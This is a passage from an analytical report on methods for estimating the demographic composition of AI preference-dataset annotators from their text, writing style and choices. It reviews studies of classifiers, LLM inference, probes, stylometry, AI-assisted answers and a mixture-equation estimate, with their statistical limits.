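A text classifier learns from writing by people whose traits are already known. Its makers convert each person's text into numbers, such as the frequency of each word, and fit a model that predicts the trait from those numbers. The auditor then applies the model to the annotators' text. (Some classifiers use only habits of style, which the next section covers.)

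Much of the training data comes from social media, where people write a great deal and sometimes describe themselves. *SPARC* (Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites RedDust, a dataset covering more than 300,000 Reddit users. Its labels come from statements in which users disclosed their age, gender, profession, family status or hobbies.

Researchers often score such classifiers with a measure called F1, which combines recall with precision. Precision is the share of people assigned to a group who really belong to it. The invented classifier from the first section labelled 26 people as women, of whom 14 were women, so its precision for women was 54% and its recall was 70%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

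F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.54 × 0.70 / (0.54 + 0.70) ≈ 0.61

Each group has its own F1 score. Weighted F1 averages these scores in proportion to group size, while macro F1 counts every group equally.

Zaman and Garimella trained a conventional classifier on data from 1,057 of the people who had donated their ChatGPT histories. It used the frequencies of words and two-word phrases, and measures of sentence length, readability, topic and mood. Its weighted F1 was 0.64 for gender, compared with 0.52 for always guessing "male". For age group it scored 0.48 against a baseline of 0.23, and for country 0.52 against 0.26.

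This test favoured the classifier, which was trained on messages that people in the same study wrote to the same chatbot. An auditor of an undocumented dataset has no such training data and would normally have to use a classifier trained on Reddit or X. Words that distinguish older from younger people when they chat with friends may not do so when they ask a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet.

### Prompting a language model

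An auditor can use a language model without labelled examples by pasting in the text, listing the possible answers and asking for the most likely one. On the ChatGPT histories, Llama 3.3 70B outscored the conventional classifier on all three traits without any training for the task.

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), an early demonstration on social media, Staab and colleagues drew attention to this ability as a privacy risk. According to Tsaprazlis and colleagues, Staab's team labelled eight attributes by hand for 520 real Reddit profiles and showed that language models could infer personal information from such text. More recent studies have compared models' guesses with what people reported about themselves rather than with labels from human readers, and one used a preference dataset.

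#### The test on PRISM

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, tested Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on conversations from PRISM. They gave it one conversation at a time and asked it to pick one option for each of seven attributes. Kimi refused to answer for 530 of the 8,011 conversations, generally those about controversial topics. The results for the other 7,481 were as follows:

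| Attribute | Kimi's score | Always guessing the largest group | Guessing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 | 50.0 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 | 33.3 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 | 25.0 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 | 25.0 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 | 33.3 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 | 25.0 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 | 33.3 |

The scores are micro-averaged F1, which pools all the guesses before calculating precision and recall. When a model gives every conversation exactly one label, the score equals accuracy, so Kimi labeled gender correctly in 58.6% of conversations.

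Kimi beat the majority baseline, which always guesses the largest group, only for English proficiency and gender. The baseline did slightly better on marital status, religion and age, and clearly better on ethnicity. Kimi did no better than chance on education.

The confusion matrices, which compare the true groups with the guessed ones, show that Kimi's guesses were heavily concentrated in a few groups. Kimi tended to describe users as White men aged 18 to 34 who were native English speakers, unmarried and not religious. It never guessed 55 or older, so a count of its guesses would put that group's share at zero. It also often chose the middle category for education, meaning vocational training or some university without a degree, although PRISM's participants tend to be highly educated.

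Kimi may have performed worse because the researchers turned off its extended reasoning to save money and scored each conversation separately, even though PRISM's IDs would have let them pool several conversations from each person. PRISM is otherwise a relatively easy case, because participants chose what to talk about.

### Probes on a model's internal activations

A model's answer may not reflect all the information it has extracted from a text. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that tries to predict a trait from those numbers:

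score for a group = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that the probe learns for that group, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results, and chooses the group with the highest score. An auditor needs labelled examples to learn the weights from and a model whose activations are accessible, which rules out most commercial models.

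Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on two smaller open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They trained separate probes for each layer, using the activations at the last token (roughly, the last word or piece of a word). In some of the later layers, the probes beat both random guessing and the majority baseline for every attribute except education in PRISM. But the scores were low, with a best macro F1 of about 0.4 when the probes had to choose among all the groups.

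The best scores rose to about 0.7 when the researchers limited the task to two groups of equal size, where random guessing would score about 0.5. Many of these comparisons were also between extremes. For PRISM, the age probe distinguished people aged 18 to 24 from those aged 55 or over, and the language probe distinguished native speakers from people who weren't fluent. An audit would also have to classify everyone in between, so 0.7 overstates how well the probes would do.

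On Community Alignment, the scores for Gemma stayed around 0.3 when the probes chose among all groups. The dataset's annotators started about three quarters of the English conversations with one of 560 ready-made prompts, which left less of their own writing to analyse.

### Whole chat histories

Models guess some traits better when they have much more of a person's writing. Zaman and Garimella had Llama 3.3 70B guess the country, gender and age group of 1,057 people, recruited through the crowdwork platform Clickworker, from their complete ChatGPT histories. They first used the same model to remove messages in which people stated their demographics outright, then compared its guesses with survey answers and Clickworker's records.

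Weighted F1 was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always guessing the largest group. These averages conceal large differences in recall:

| Group | People | Share identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| India | 456 | 95% |
| Brazil | 205 | 81% |
| Nigeria | 206 | 75% |
| Pakistan | 190 | 53% |
| Men | 697 | 89% |
| Women | 360 | 50% |
| Aged 18–24 | 389 | 69% |
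| Aged 25–34 | 424 | 51% |
| Aged 35–44 | 185 | 35% |
| Aged 45 or over | 59 | 0% |

The model labelled 165 of the 360 women as men, but only 56 of the 697 men as women. An auditor who simply counted its guesses would have estimated that women made up 23% of the people it classified, when their true share was 34%. The auditor would also have reported that 11% of the participants lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, though none did.

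### Why the results differ

The ChatGPT study seems much more encouraging than the PRISM study, but part of the difference comes from how the results were scored. Always guessing "male" for the ChatGPT users is right 66% of the time, but its weighted F1 is only 0.52 because F1 for women is zero. The model was right 76% of the time, a gain of ten percentage points, close to Kimi's gain of nine points on PRISM.

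Weighted F1 can also rise simply because a sample is less balanced. In a subgroup of 212 Indian participants, 82% of whom were men, the model's weighted F1 for gender was 0.88 instead of 0.76, but the model still identified only 53% of the women.

The choice of attributes also matters. The ChatGPT study got its best result on country, which Kimi wasn't asked to guess. People reveal their country through their language, currency and local references. Many Brazilians wrote in Portuguese, which none of the other three countries uses widely. A request for a recipe may reveal less about a person's religion or education than about their country.

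The third difference is the amount of text. The ChatGPT histories averaged roughly a thousand messages per person, while Kimi received one conversation. Using the full ChatGPT histories instead of the first 5% of each raised accuracy from 59% to 81% for country, but only from 73% to 76% for gender.

A test on very short texts also suggests that length isn't decisive for guessing gender. In an appendix to *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues report how well three models guessed the traits of 1,000 people from single posts on X, averaging 92 characters. The people had reported nine traits in YouGov surveys. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to guess for most posts, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually answered. It was right about gender 69% of the time, against a baseline of 54%.

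| Study | Text used for each guess | Accuracy for gender | Always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neplenbroek and colleagues | One conversation | 59% | 50% |
| Zaman and Garimella | Complete ChatGPT history | 76% | 66% |
| Pagan and colleagues | One post on X | 69% | 54% |

Claude's result includes only the posts for which it gave a guess, so the 15-point gain may be overstated. It did slightly better than base rates on political ideology (35% against 31%) and no better on the remaining seven attributes. Its 79% accuracy on race was the same as an auditor would get by labeling everyone White.

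The PRISM test is the better guide for a typical preference dataset, because PRISM is itself a preference dataset and an auditor without annotator IDs has to judge each conversation separately, as Kimi did. With IDs, an auditor of HH-RLHF could have pooled an average of nearly 1,500 comparisons per worker, comparable to a long ChatGPT history.

Community Alignment has annotator IDs, but Meta supplied many of the opening prompts. Pooling each annotator's text would probably help most with guessing country, which the dataset already records.

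### Topic in place of identity

Much of the demographic information in a prompt comes from its subject. In PRISM, younger and unmarried participants were more likely to discuss looking for a job, and women were more likely to discuss travel and relationships. In the data from X, news and social issues accounted for 15% of posts by people aged 18 to 24 and 49% of posts by people aged 65 or over.

A classifier can use these patterns without detecting anything else about the writer, but this works only if people choose their subjects the way the people in its training data did. If a developer asks everyone to discuss retirement savings, the classifier may label the annotators as old. One of Community Alignment's ready-made prompts asks for cafés in Pondicherry, a city in India. Any method that relied on topic would classify an American who received that prompt as Indian.

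This confounding affects PRISM too. PRISM asked participants to discuss something controversial or related to their values in 61% of the conversations, which presumably made some participants' topic choices more alike.

To check whether a classifier depends on topic, an auditor can test it on people who are talking about the same thing. Tsaprazlis and colleagues ran a similar test on podcast transcripts. They gave models about 200 words from one speaker and a sample from another, and asked whether the two speakers were of the same sex. When the speakers came from different episodes, GPT-5-mini had an error rate of 38%, where chance is 50%. When they came from the same episode, and so were more likely to share a topic, its error rate rose to 44%. Llama 3.3 70B had an error rate of 42% in both cases. For age, both models were close to chance.

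The speakers hadn't reported their sex or age, and software had inferred both from their voices. Human listeners agreed with the software on sex for 98% of a small sample but on age group for only 64%, which makes the results for age harder to interpret.

### Stereotyped errors

On the ChatGPT histories, the model misclassified 46% of the women as men but only 8% of the men as women, whereas random errors might have been about equally common in both directions. Zaman and Garimella examined 600 of the model's explanations and found that it repeatedly associated technical subjects with men, technical skill with Western countries, fluent English with Americans, and modern software or interests with young people.

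A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, so they are weak evidence on their own. The model's errors are consistent with them, since 91% of the times it guessed a country outside the study, it guessed the United States or the United Kingdom. But it also confused neighbouring countries and wrongly placed about 60 people in India.

More text doesn't necessarily correct a stereotype. The model identified 46% of the women after reading a quarter of each history, 51% after reading half and 50% after reading everything. If a model associates programming with men, it will treat each programming question a woman asks as further evidence that she is a man. Adding annotators doesn't help either, because the errors all push the estimate in the same direction.

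Writing style can cause similar mistakes. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match the answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old's answer was formal and cautious, while the oldest writer's was about ice hockey. DeepSeek V4 attributed the teenager's answer to an adult in 38 of 42 trials. Claude Fable 5 attributed it correctly in 33 of 36, which suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal. The experiment can't show how common such mistakes are, because it used only three texts and their style conflicted with the writers' ages.

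Keeping only the guesses in which a model expresses high confidence may not improve accuracy. Confidence was unrelated to accuracy for two of Lee's six models and higher for wrong answers in three others. Telling the model where the text came from can also make its guesses worse. When Lee mentioned a community-college biology exam, Claude Fable 5's accuracy across the three answers fell from 94% to 69%.

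### Defaulting to the largest group

Guessing the largest group can give the most correct guesses about individuals and still ruin an estimate of composition. In the YouGov data, 787 of the 1,000 authors were White and 86 were Black. Suppose 30% of the Black authors and 10% of the White authors use a certain phrase. That is about 26 Black authors and 79 White authors, so an author who uses the phrase is still about three times as likely to be White as Black. A classifier designed to maximize correct answers should guess "White" for all of them.

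If all its evidence is no stronger than this, it will label nobody as Black. It would need a clue more than nine times as common among Black authors as among White ones to change its guess. Claude's results on single posts came close to this extreme. It correctly identified 96% of the White authors but only 17% of the Black authors, 22% of the Hispanic authors and at most 3% of those in each remaining group.

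An auditor can reduce this problem by asking the model for probabilities instead of a single label, or by correcting the count for known errors, as a later section explains. The probabilities are useful only if the model's assumptions about group sizes fit the dataset. Llama tended to place people in the United States, perhaps because of its training text, but the study included no Americans.

### Training labels from people who disclose

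To train or test a classifier, researchers need people whose traits they know, and the easiest to find are people who state those traits themselves. RedDust relies on Reddit users who described themselves. Yang and colleagues searched X for people posting about their own birthdays, then discarded anyone whose gender or race seemed ambiguous.

People who post "turning 25 today" may also use more slang or emoji, or tell more personal stories, than other 25-year-olds. A classifier trained on their posts learns how people who disclose their age write, and testing it on similar people won't show how well it works on others. Yang and colleagues removed the birthday posts, which prevents the classifier from using the stated age but doesn't make the people who wrote them typical. An auditor most needs to classify the annotators who never mention their age, and they are missing from both the training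 data and the test data.

PRISM and the YouGov data are better tests in this respect because participants answered a questionnaire whether or not their writing revealed anything about them. On both datasets, models beat the majority baseline for gender but for few other traits.

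## Guessing origin and group from writing style

The classifiers in the previous section relied heavily on what people wrote about. Stylometry measures how they write, through habits such as their function words, spelling and punctuation. An auditor might hope that these habits persist when the subject changes, for example when someone has to explain a choice between two answers about pensions.

### How a style classifier works

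The auditor first chooses features that depend as little as possible on the topic. Function words, such as "the", "of" and "but", are useful because nearly every text contains them. Spelling and punctuation also vary between writers, and some constructions are much more common in one dialect than in others. Speakers of African American English, for example, may say "she be working" to mean that she works regularly.

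The auditor next turns each text into numbers, usually rates per 1,000 words, and fits a classifier to texts by people whose background is known. The auditor then tests the classifier on texts by different people about different topics. If people or topics overlap between the training and test data, the classifier can succeed by recognising those instead of the writers' background.

A dialect classifier uses such features to guess which national or regional variety of a language somebody writes. Suppose an auditor trains one on equal numbers of Americans and Indians, and 90% of the Indians and 5% of the Americans use British spellings such as "colour". A writer in this sample who uses British spelling has a 95% chance of being Indian. The auditor then applies the classifier to a dataset whose annotators are half American and half Kenyan. Kenyan schools also teach British spelling, and if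 Kenyans use it as often as Indians do, the classifier will label 47.5% of the annotators Indian, although none are. The spelling can support a conclusion that somebody writes British-derived English, but the classifier could only label each writer American or Indian.

### Tests on other kinds of text

Much of the early work on guessing authors' traits was done at PAN, a series of competitions in text analysis. In PAN's *Author Profiling 2017*, competitors had to work out an author's gender and language variety from a Twitter feed. The organisers distinguished this task, called author profiling, from identifying an individual author.

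The 2016 competition was closer to an auditor's situation. Rangel, Rosso and colleagues explain in *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016* that competitors trained their systems to guess age and gender from tweets, and the organisers tested them on blogs, essays, reviews and other social media. A system that relied on hashtags could be less accurate on essays, which contain few of them. An auditor who trains a classifier on social media and applies it to chatbot prompts takes the same risk.

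Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, note that classifiers for traits such as age and gender still generally overfit the domain they learned from, picking up quirks of one kind of text that don't carry over to others. They did not train such a classifier on one kind of text and evaluate it on preference data, which is the test an auditor would most want.

### Recognising a person and recognising a group

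Writing style can be very good evidence of which individual wrote something. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four annotators who judged how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one followed from the other, and explained each judgment in writing. The researchers trained classifiers to guess which of the four had written an explanation, then tested them on unseen sentence pairs. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

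Simple measures of style, such as length and the use of words like "might", identified the right annotator 50.2% of the time. An embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, did worse at 41.9% when it covered the sentence pair as well as the annotator's response. Explanations of the same pair tend to resemble each other whoever writes them. To reduce this effect, Chen and colleagues made separate embeddings of the sentence pair (q) and the annotator's response (r), and removed the part of r that pointed in the same direction as q:

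r′ = r − (r · q) q

Here r · q measures how much the two embeddings overlap. With this adjustment, the classifier identified the annotator from a single response 57.3% of the time. When the researchers averaged 50 responses by the same person, accuracy rose to 96.4%. Averaging helps because a person's habits recur across responses while the subject matter changes.

Some of those habits concern judgment rather than style. Each response included a label as well as an explanation, and one of the four annotators chose "neutral" more often than the others. The classifier may have used such preferences to tell annotators apart.

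The 96.4% figure is not evidence that a classifier could identify the annotators' demographics. The classifier learned from earlier responses by the same four people, and the experiment did not involve their age, gender or origin. Four people are also too few to show which writing habits belong to a group. Suppose two were women and two were men, and the researchers ranked all four by how often they used commas. Even if comma use were unrelated to gender, both women would rank above both men, or both below, one time in three. Among 30 habits unrelated to gender, about ten would appear to separate the women from the men perfectly. With ten women and ten men, the chance for each habit would fall to about one in 92,000. To learn how groups write, an auditor therefore needs text from many people rather than more text from the same few.

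#### When the real author is missing

Wyss and Overdorf provide better evidence that style is related to group membership. They collected comments by Reddit users who displayed their native language, gender or year of birth in a tag beside their username. For each test, they trained a classifier on about 5,000 words by each of 4, 8 or 16 candidate authors. They then used it to predict which candidate had written a new comment of at least 128 words.

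When the real author was on the list, the classifier identified them roughly 80–90% of the time with four candidates and 70% with 16. The mix of groups on the list made little difference, and the classifier's error rate did not differ significantly between groups.

They then took the real author off the list, so that every answer was wrong. The classifier tended to choose someone of the same gender or generation as the real author, and to attribute non-native speakers' comments to other non-native speakers. The tendency was not statistically significant in every test. Among Generation Z authors, for example, it appeared with 8 and 16 candidates but not with 4.

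This suggests that people in the same group write somewhat alike on average. It does not show how accurately a classifier could identify a new author's group. The comments came from users' wider posting histories, so shared interests may explain part of the similarity.

HH-RLHF's records have no annotator IDs, so an auditor might also want to use authorship methods to group records that seem to come from the same person and pool that person's text. But the auditor has no known samples from each worker to train on, and mistakes would tend to merge workers with similar backgrounds. In Wyss and Overdorf's tests, the methods tended more strongly to confuse non-native speakers with one another when they shared a native language. If a dataset's Filipino workers wrote more alike than its American workers, the auditor would merge more of the Filipinos and underestimate their share of the annotators.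 The estimate of their share of the judgments would be less affected, because merging two people from the same group does not move any judgments to another group.

### The "delve" case

The best-known attempt to infer annotators' origin from style used a chatbot's writing and no text by the annotators. After ChatGPT appeared, readers noticed that "delve" had become oddly common. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) found that the frequency of "delves" in biomedical abstracts rose from 0.21 per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024.

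In April 2024, Alex Hern of the *Guardian* wrote that "delve" was much more frequent in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States. He argued that the African workers who trained the models had supplied examples in their own English, and that the result was a system that "writes slightly like an African". Ugwuanyi (2026) quotes and criticises this explanation in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*. The programmer Simon Willison shared Hern's article in a blog post, *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, and called the idea "a pretty solid theory".

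The theory requires that Africans wrote or ranked many of the answers that shaped ChatGPT's vocabulary and that they favoured "delve" more than other annotators would have, but the evidence for both claims is weak.

#### What the Kenyan workers did

People who link ChatGPT's style to Africa often cite the *TIME* report *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023). It describes about three dozen workers in Kenya whom the outsourcing firm Sama employed to label passages of text for OpenAI. The workers labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to build a detector that could filter toxic text out of ChatGPT's answers and out of training data.

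These workers labelled text for toxicity. They did not compare chatbot answers or write example answers, so their word choices had no obvious way to influence ChatGPT's prose. Other Africans may have compared or written answers, since OpenAI does not name its outsourcing partners. But in the survey of InstructGPT's contractors, which covered only 19 people, the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi.

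#### Is "delve" an African word?

Ugwuanyi checked how often "delve into" appears in a large collection of news from different countries. Malaysia, Hong Kong and India had some of the highest rates, while Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top. Juzek and Ward searched the International Corpus of English, which contains samples from many countries, for "delve" and 20 other words that ChatGPT overuses. They found no variety of English in which the words were especially common.

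Neither check rules out the theory. News may differ from the business English that Hern described. The overall rate of "delve into" in news was stable from 2018 to 2022 and almost tripled in 2023, so a country's rate in recent news may partly reflect how much its journalists use chatbots. Most of the country samples in the International Corpus contain only about a million words, and "delve" occurs one to four times per million words in the other collections of human writing that Juzek and Ward examined. A sample from a country where people used it three times as often might contain only a handful of extra examples.

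Nigerians who objected to treating "delve" as a sign of AI writing pointed out that they had learned such words at school. One commenter Ugwuanyi quotes called these "written-first" words, typical of people who grew up where English was not the spoken language. That describes much of the world, including the Philippines and Bangladesh.

#### The experiments

Juzek and Ward also tested whether people prefer the suspect words. In the 2024 study, 201 participants in India compared pairs of scientific abstracts, one with several of the words and one without. They had no significant preference overall, but when an abstract's first sentence contained "delve", they tended to choose the other abstract, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI.

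In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), the same researchers chose the words more systematically. They had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B continue almost 10,000 biomedical abstracts. One had only its initial training, and the other also had later training that included learning from human preferences. The version with the later training used many words far more often. "Nuanced", for instance, rose from 0.6 to 51.4 per million words.

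The researchers then made 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length and content, with more of these words in one than in the other. They recruited 400 people on Prolific, all from Global South countries where English has official status or many speakers. Of these, 90% were from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. After excluding 187 people, mostly for failing attention checks, the researchers had 4,039 choices. Participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

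Juzek and Ward report this preference as highly significant, but their main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each participant made about 19 of them. A second analysis, which allows for differences between participants and between pairs, also puts the average at 52.4%. Its reported z-score of 33 is for the difference between that average and zero, but the average should be compared with 50%. The same figures imply a margin of error of about three points, or a range from 49.3% to 55.5%, which includes 50%, meaning no preference.

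The experiment did not test "delve" either. The word had become notorious, so the researchers removed every abstract that contained it or any of the 20 other words on their earlier list.

#### Why the result does not identify the annotators

Even a well-established 52.4% preference for the suspect wording would not show that ChatGPT's annotators were African, because nobody gave the same pairs to a comparison group. If Americans also chose the suspect wording 52.4% of the time, finding it in a model's output would not be evidence of where the model's annotators lived. If Americans had no preference, someone like the participants would be only 1.05 times as likely as an American to choose the suspect wording. The Indian participants can't serve as the comparison group, because they read different abstracts, which ChatGPT had been instructed to write using particular words.

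Juzek and Ward themselves suggest other explanations. People who do this work tend to be young, and almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots spread, so the preference could be generational. Participants in the 2025 experiment averaged 30 years old. The task could also explain the preference, because someone who has to skim two technical abstracts on an unfamiliar subject may take sophisticated vocabulary as a sign of quality, whatever their nationality. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the same pairs of abstracts to younger and older people in several countries, with and without time pressure.

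The choice of participants also makes the argument partly circular. Juzek and Ward recruited in the Global South because companies often hire annotators there, citing Perrigo's report on toxicity labelling among other sources. They assumed where the annotators came from, so their experiment can't establish it.

A model's dialect can in any case have several sources. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) compares American with British English and finds an advantage for American English in the text used for initial training, in the data used for later training, and in what models write. A chatbot that writes "color" may therefore have had no American annotators. (The next section discusses how much a reward model inherits from the language model it is built on.)

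### What hides an annotator's style

An auditor who has the annotators' own text will often have too little of it. Suppose one person uses "the" 50 times per 1,000 words and another uses it 60 times. In a 100-word message, they would use it about five and six times, but each person's count would typically vary by about two from message to message. In 5,000 words, the expected counts are 250 and 300, and the typical variation is only about 16. Wyss and Overdorf needed about 5,000 words per person, and even their test comments were longer than many chatbot prompts.

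Instructions can make people with different backgrounds write alike. Ugwuanyi argues that developers usually tell annotators to prioritise correctness and consistency, which in practice favours standard English. If a company asks for American spelling, a careful Kenyan annotator will look American to a classifier that relies on spelling. Spellcheckers have a similar effect.

Second-language writing is difficult to treat as a single class because it appears to vary with the writer's native language. In Wyss and Overdorf's study, the classifier confused non-native speakers with one another less often when they had different native languages than when they all shared one. A classifier trained on Spanish speakers' English may therefore be little use for recognising Korean speakers. The study's sample favoured fluent people because each user had to have written at least 6,280 words in English,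 so less fluent annotators might be easier to recognise.

Using a language model as the dialect classifier may introduce stereotypes. In an experiment Ugwuanyi describes, a researcher asked ChatGPT-4 to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English, and the model exaggerated the variety's features and borrowed heavily from Nigerian Pidgin. A model with this stereotype could easily fail to recognize a Nigerian annotator who writes in formal English.

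### Text that annotators produced with AI

Some annotators now paste in text from a chatbot, so the text carries the chatbot's style. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin paid Americans on two platforms to complete the same five-minute survey about drones (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They recorded copying and pasting, and asked participants whether they had used AI. They suspected a participant of using AI if the participant admitted it, copied the survey's text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or pasted an answer to every open question.

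| Platform and version of the survey | Participants | Suspected of using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, five minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, ten minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, five minutes, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk, five minutes | 49 | 83.7% |

The samples are small. The 8% represents four people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19% on Prolific, and from about 70% to 93% on Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin could not confirm that any particular answer came from AI, and their method would also flag someone who wrote every answer in a separate document. But the gap between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of the accounts may have been coordinated.

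Estimates from other studies fall between these extremes. Xu and Malkin cite one in which 34% of online survey participants said they had used AI, and an earlier one that estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used it when summarising text. The task, pay and year all differ, so an auditor can't simply apply one of these rates to a preference dataset.

The suspected AI answers resembled one another more than the human answers did. On a question about data handling, they were also much longer, with a median of 31 words against 12. Longer answers give style classifiers more of the text they need, but the extra words would reflect the chatbot's habits instead of the annotator's.

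Removing such text afterwards is difficult. An auditor normally sees only the finished answers, with no record of pasting. In Xu and Malkin's study, two people who judged the answers by reading them accepted 11 participants whom the other checks had flagged. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of researchers in which 44 of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers had noticed AI-written ones. Six of those 44 had kept some in their data without marking them. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that it is not yet feasible to reliably distinguish human answers from AI-assisted ones in this setting.

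The effect on a demographic estimate could be large. Suppose half the annotators in a dataset are Indian and half are American, and a classifier correctly labels all text people wrote themselves but labels all AI text as American. If 8% of each group use AI, the auditor will estimate that 46% of the annotators are Indian. At the rate Xu and Malkin found on Mechanical Turk, the estimate would be 8%. If Indian annotators used AI more than Americans did, perhaps to polish a second language, the estimate would be even lower.

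The collection date helps an auditor judge this risk. Anthropic gathered HH-RLHF before ChatGPT was released, so its workers are unlikely to have used chatbots on anything like this scale. PRISM recruited participants on Prolific about a year after the release. For newer datasets, the platform or developer may have records of typing and pasting that could identify suspect answers, but the auditor would have to ask for them.

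## Inferring who chose from what was chosen

Every preference dataset records choices, even when its annotators wrote nothing. If two groups tend to choose differently, the overall pattern of choices depends on how many judgments each group made. An auditor can try to infer the demographic composition from that pattern.

### The mixture equation

Take comparisons in which one reply includes a safety warning and the other doesn't. Let p_A be how often members of group A choose the reply with the warning, p_B the same rate for group B, and a group A's share of the judgments. If every annotator belongs to one of the two groups, the overall rate T is a weighted average:

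T = a × p_A + (1 − a) × p_B

Solving for a gives:

a = (T − p_B) / (p_A − p_B)

Suppose group A chooses the warning 54% of the time and group B 50%, and the dataset's annotators chose it 51.6% of the time. The annotators' rate is 1.6 points above group B's, which is 40% of the 4-point gap between the groups, so group A made 40% of the judgments. Goodman's regression uses the same weighted average, but it estimates the groups' rates when their shares are known.

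The advantages of this method are that it needs no names, text or annotator IDs and that it estimates composition by judgments. But it works only under three demanding conditions. The auditor must know both groups' rates on the same prompts and pairs of replies, or on a fair sample of them. Those rates must differ, because the formula divides by the gap between them. And the annotators must choose as other members of their groups would, even though a company selected and instructed them.

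Annotators from neither group also distort the estimate, since the formula treats them as some mixture of A and B. With three groups, two shares are unknown, so the auditor needs at least two kinds of item, each with a different pattern of differences between the groups.

### How small errors become large ones

In the example, T rises by only four points as group A's share goes from 0% to 100%, so each point of error in T moves the estimated share by 25 percentage points. If the observed rate were 50.6% instead of 51.6%, group A's estimated share would be 15%, and at 52.6% it would be 65%.

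Even in a fairly large dataset of about 9,600 independent judgments, the 95% margin of error for a rate near 50% is one point either way. With a four-point gap between the groups, the auditor would need about 240,000 judgments to estimate group A's share to within five points, which is more than Community Alignment contains. With a 20-point gap, 9,600 would be enough.

These figures assume that the auditor knows the groups' rates exactly. If each rate also came from a sample of 9,600 judgments, the margin for group A's share would grow from 25 points to about 31.

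Judgments by the same person aren't independent, either, and this can matter much more. Suppose each of HH-RLHF's 169,352 comparisons offered a choice about a warning. If all members of a group had the same taste for warnings, the margin would be about six points. But only 115 people produced the data. If individuals' rates typically differed from their group's average by ten points, the margin would be about 46 points, even if everyone did the same amount of work. A few workers with an unusual liking for warnings could make the dataset look as if it came from group A.

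Sometimes the formula gives an impossible answer. An observed rate of 49% would imply that group A made −25% of the judgments, so either a condition has failed or the observed rate is off by chance. An auditor can't detect an error this way if the answer still falls between 0% and 100%.

### When more items help

An auditor can combine many kinds of comparison. If d_i is the gap between the groups' rates on item i, and y_i is 1 when the annotator chose the response in question and 0 otherwise, the usual least-squares estimate is:

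a = Σ d_i (y_i − p_Bi) / Σ d_i²

The items with the largest gaps are the most informative. One item with a 20-point gap provides about as much information as 25 items with four-point gaps. Random errors tend to cancel as the auditor adds items, so in principle thousands of items with small gaps could produce a precise estimate.

Errors that push every item in the same direction don't cancel out. Suppose the developer's instructions made everyone choose the warning two percentage points more often. The observed rate would be 53.6%, and the auditor would estimate group A's share at 90%. More comparisons of the same kind would make the auditor more confident in that estimate without correcting the error.

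The auditor could correct some shared biases by adding comparisons on which group A likes warnings less than group B does, say 46% against 50%. With the same instructions, the observed rate on these comparisons would be 50.4%, which implies a share of −10%. The average of 90% and −10% is 40%, the correct share.

Balancing the items works only if the bias is unrelated to the differences between the groups. OpenAI screened applicants for InstructGPT labeling work partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. If group A's tastes were closer to the researchers', the people who passed from either group would resemble group A on item after item. Balancing wouldn't help, because the bias would change direction whenever the difference between the groups did.

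### Where the group rates would come from

The largest public source of choices with demographic labels is probably HUMAINE, a dataset built by Prolific. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes how 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talked to two anonymous models at a time and picked the better one. Rankings differed most by age. A model's rank among the 28 differed by an average of 2.8 places between an age group and the whole sample, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over.

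These differences are real, but an auditor can't easily put them into the equation. Participants chose their own topics, so young and old people weren't judging the same items. The rates also depend on the question asked. Participants declared a tie about 10% of the time when they picked an overall winner and 65% of the time when they compared the models' trustworthiness, ethics and safety. That difference is about 20 times the difference between people aged 18 to 34, who declared a tie in 9.7% of comparisons, and people aged 55 or over, who did so in 12.5%. Tie rates would therefore be hard to use for estimating the ages of Chatbot Arena's voters.

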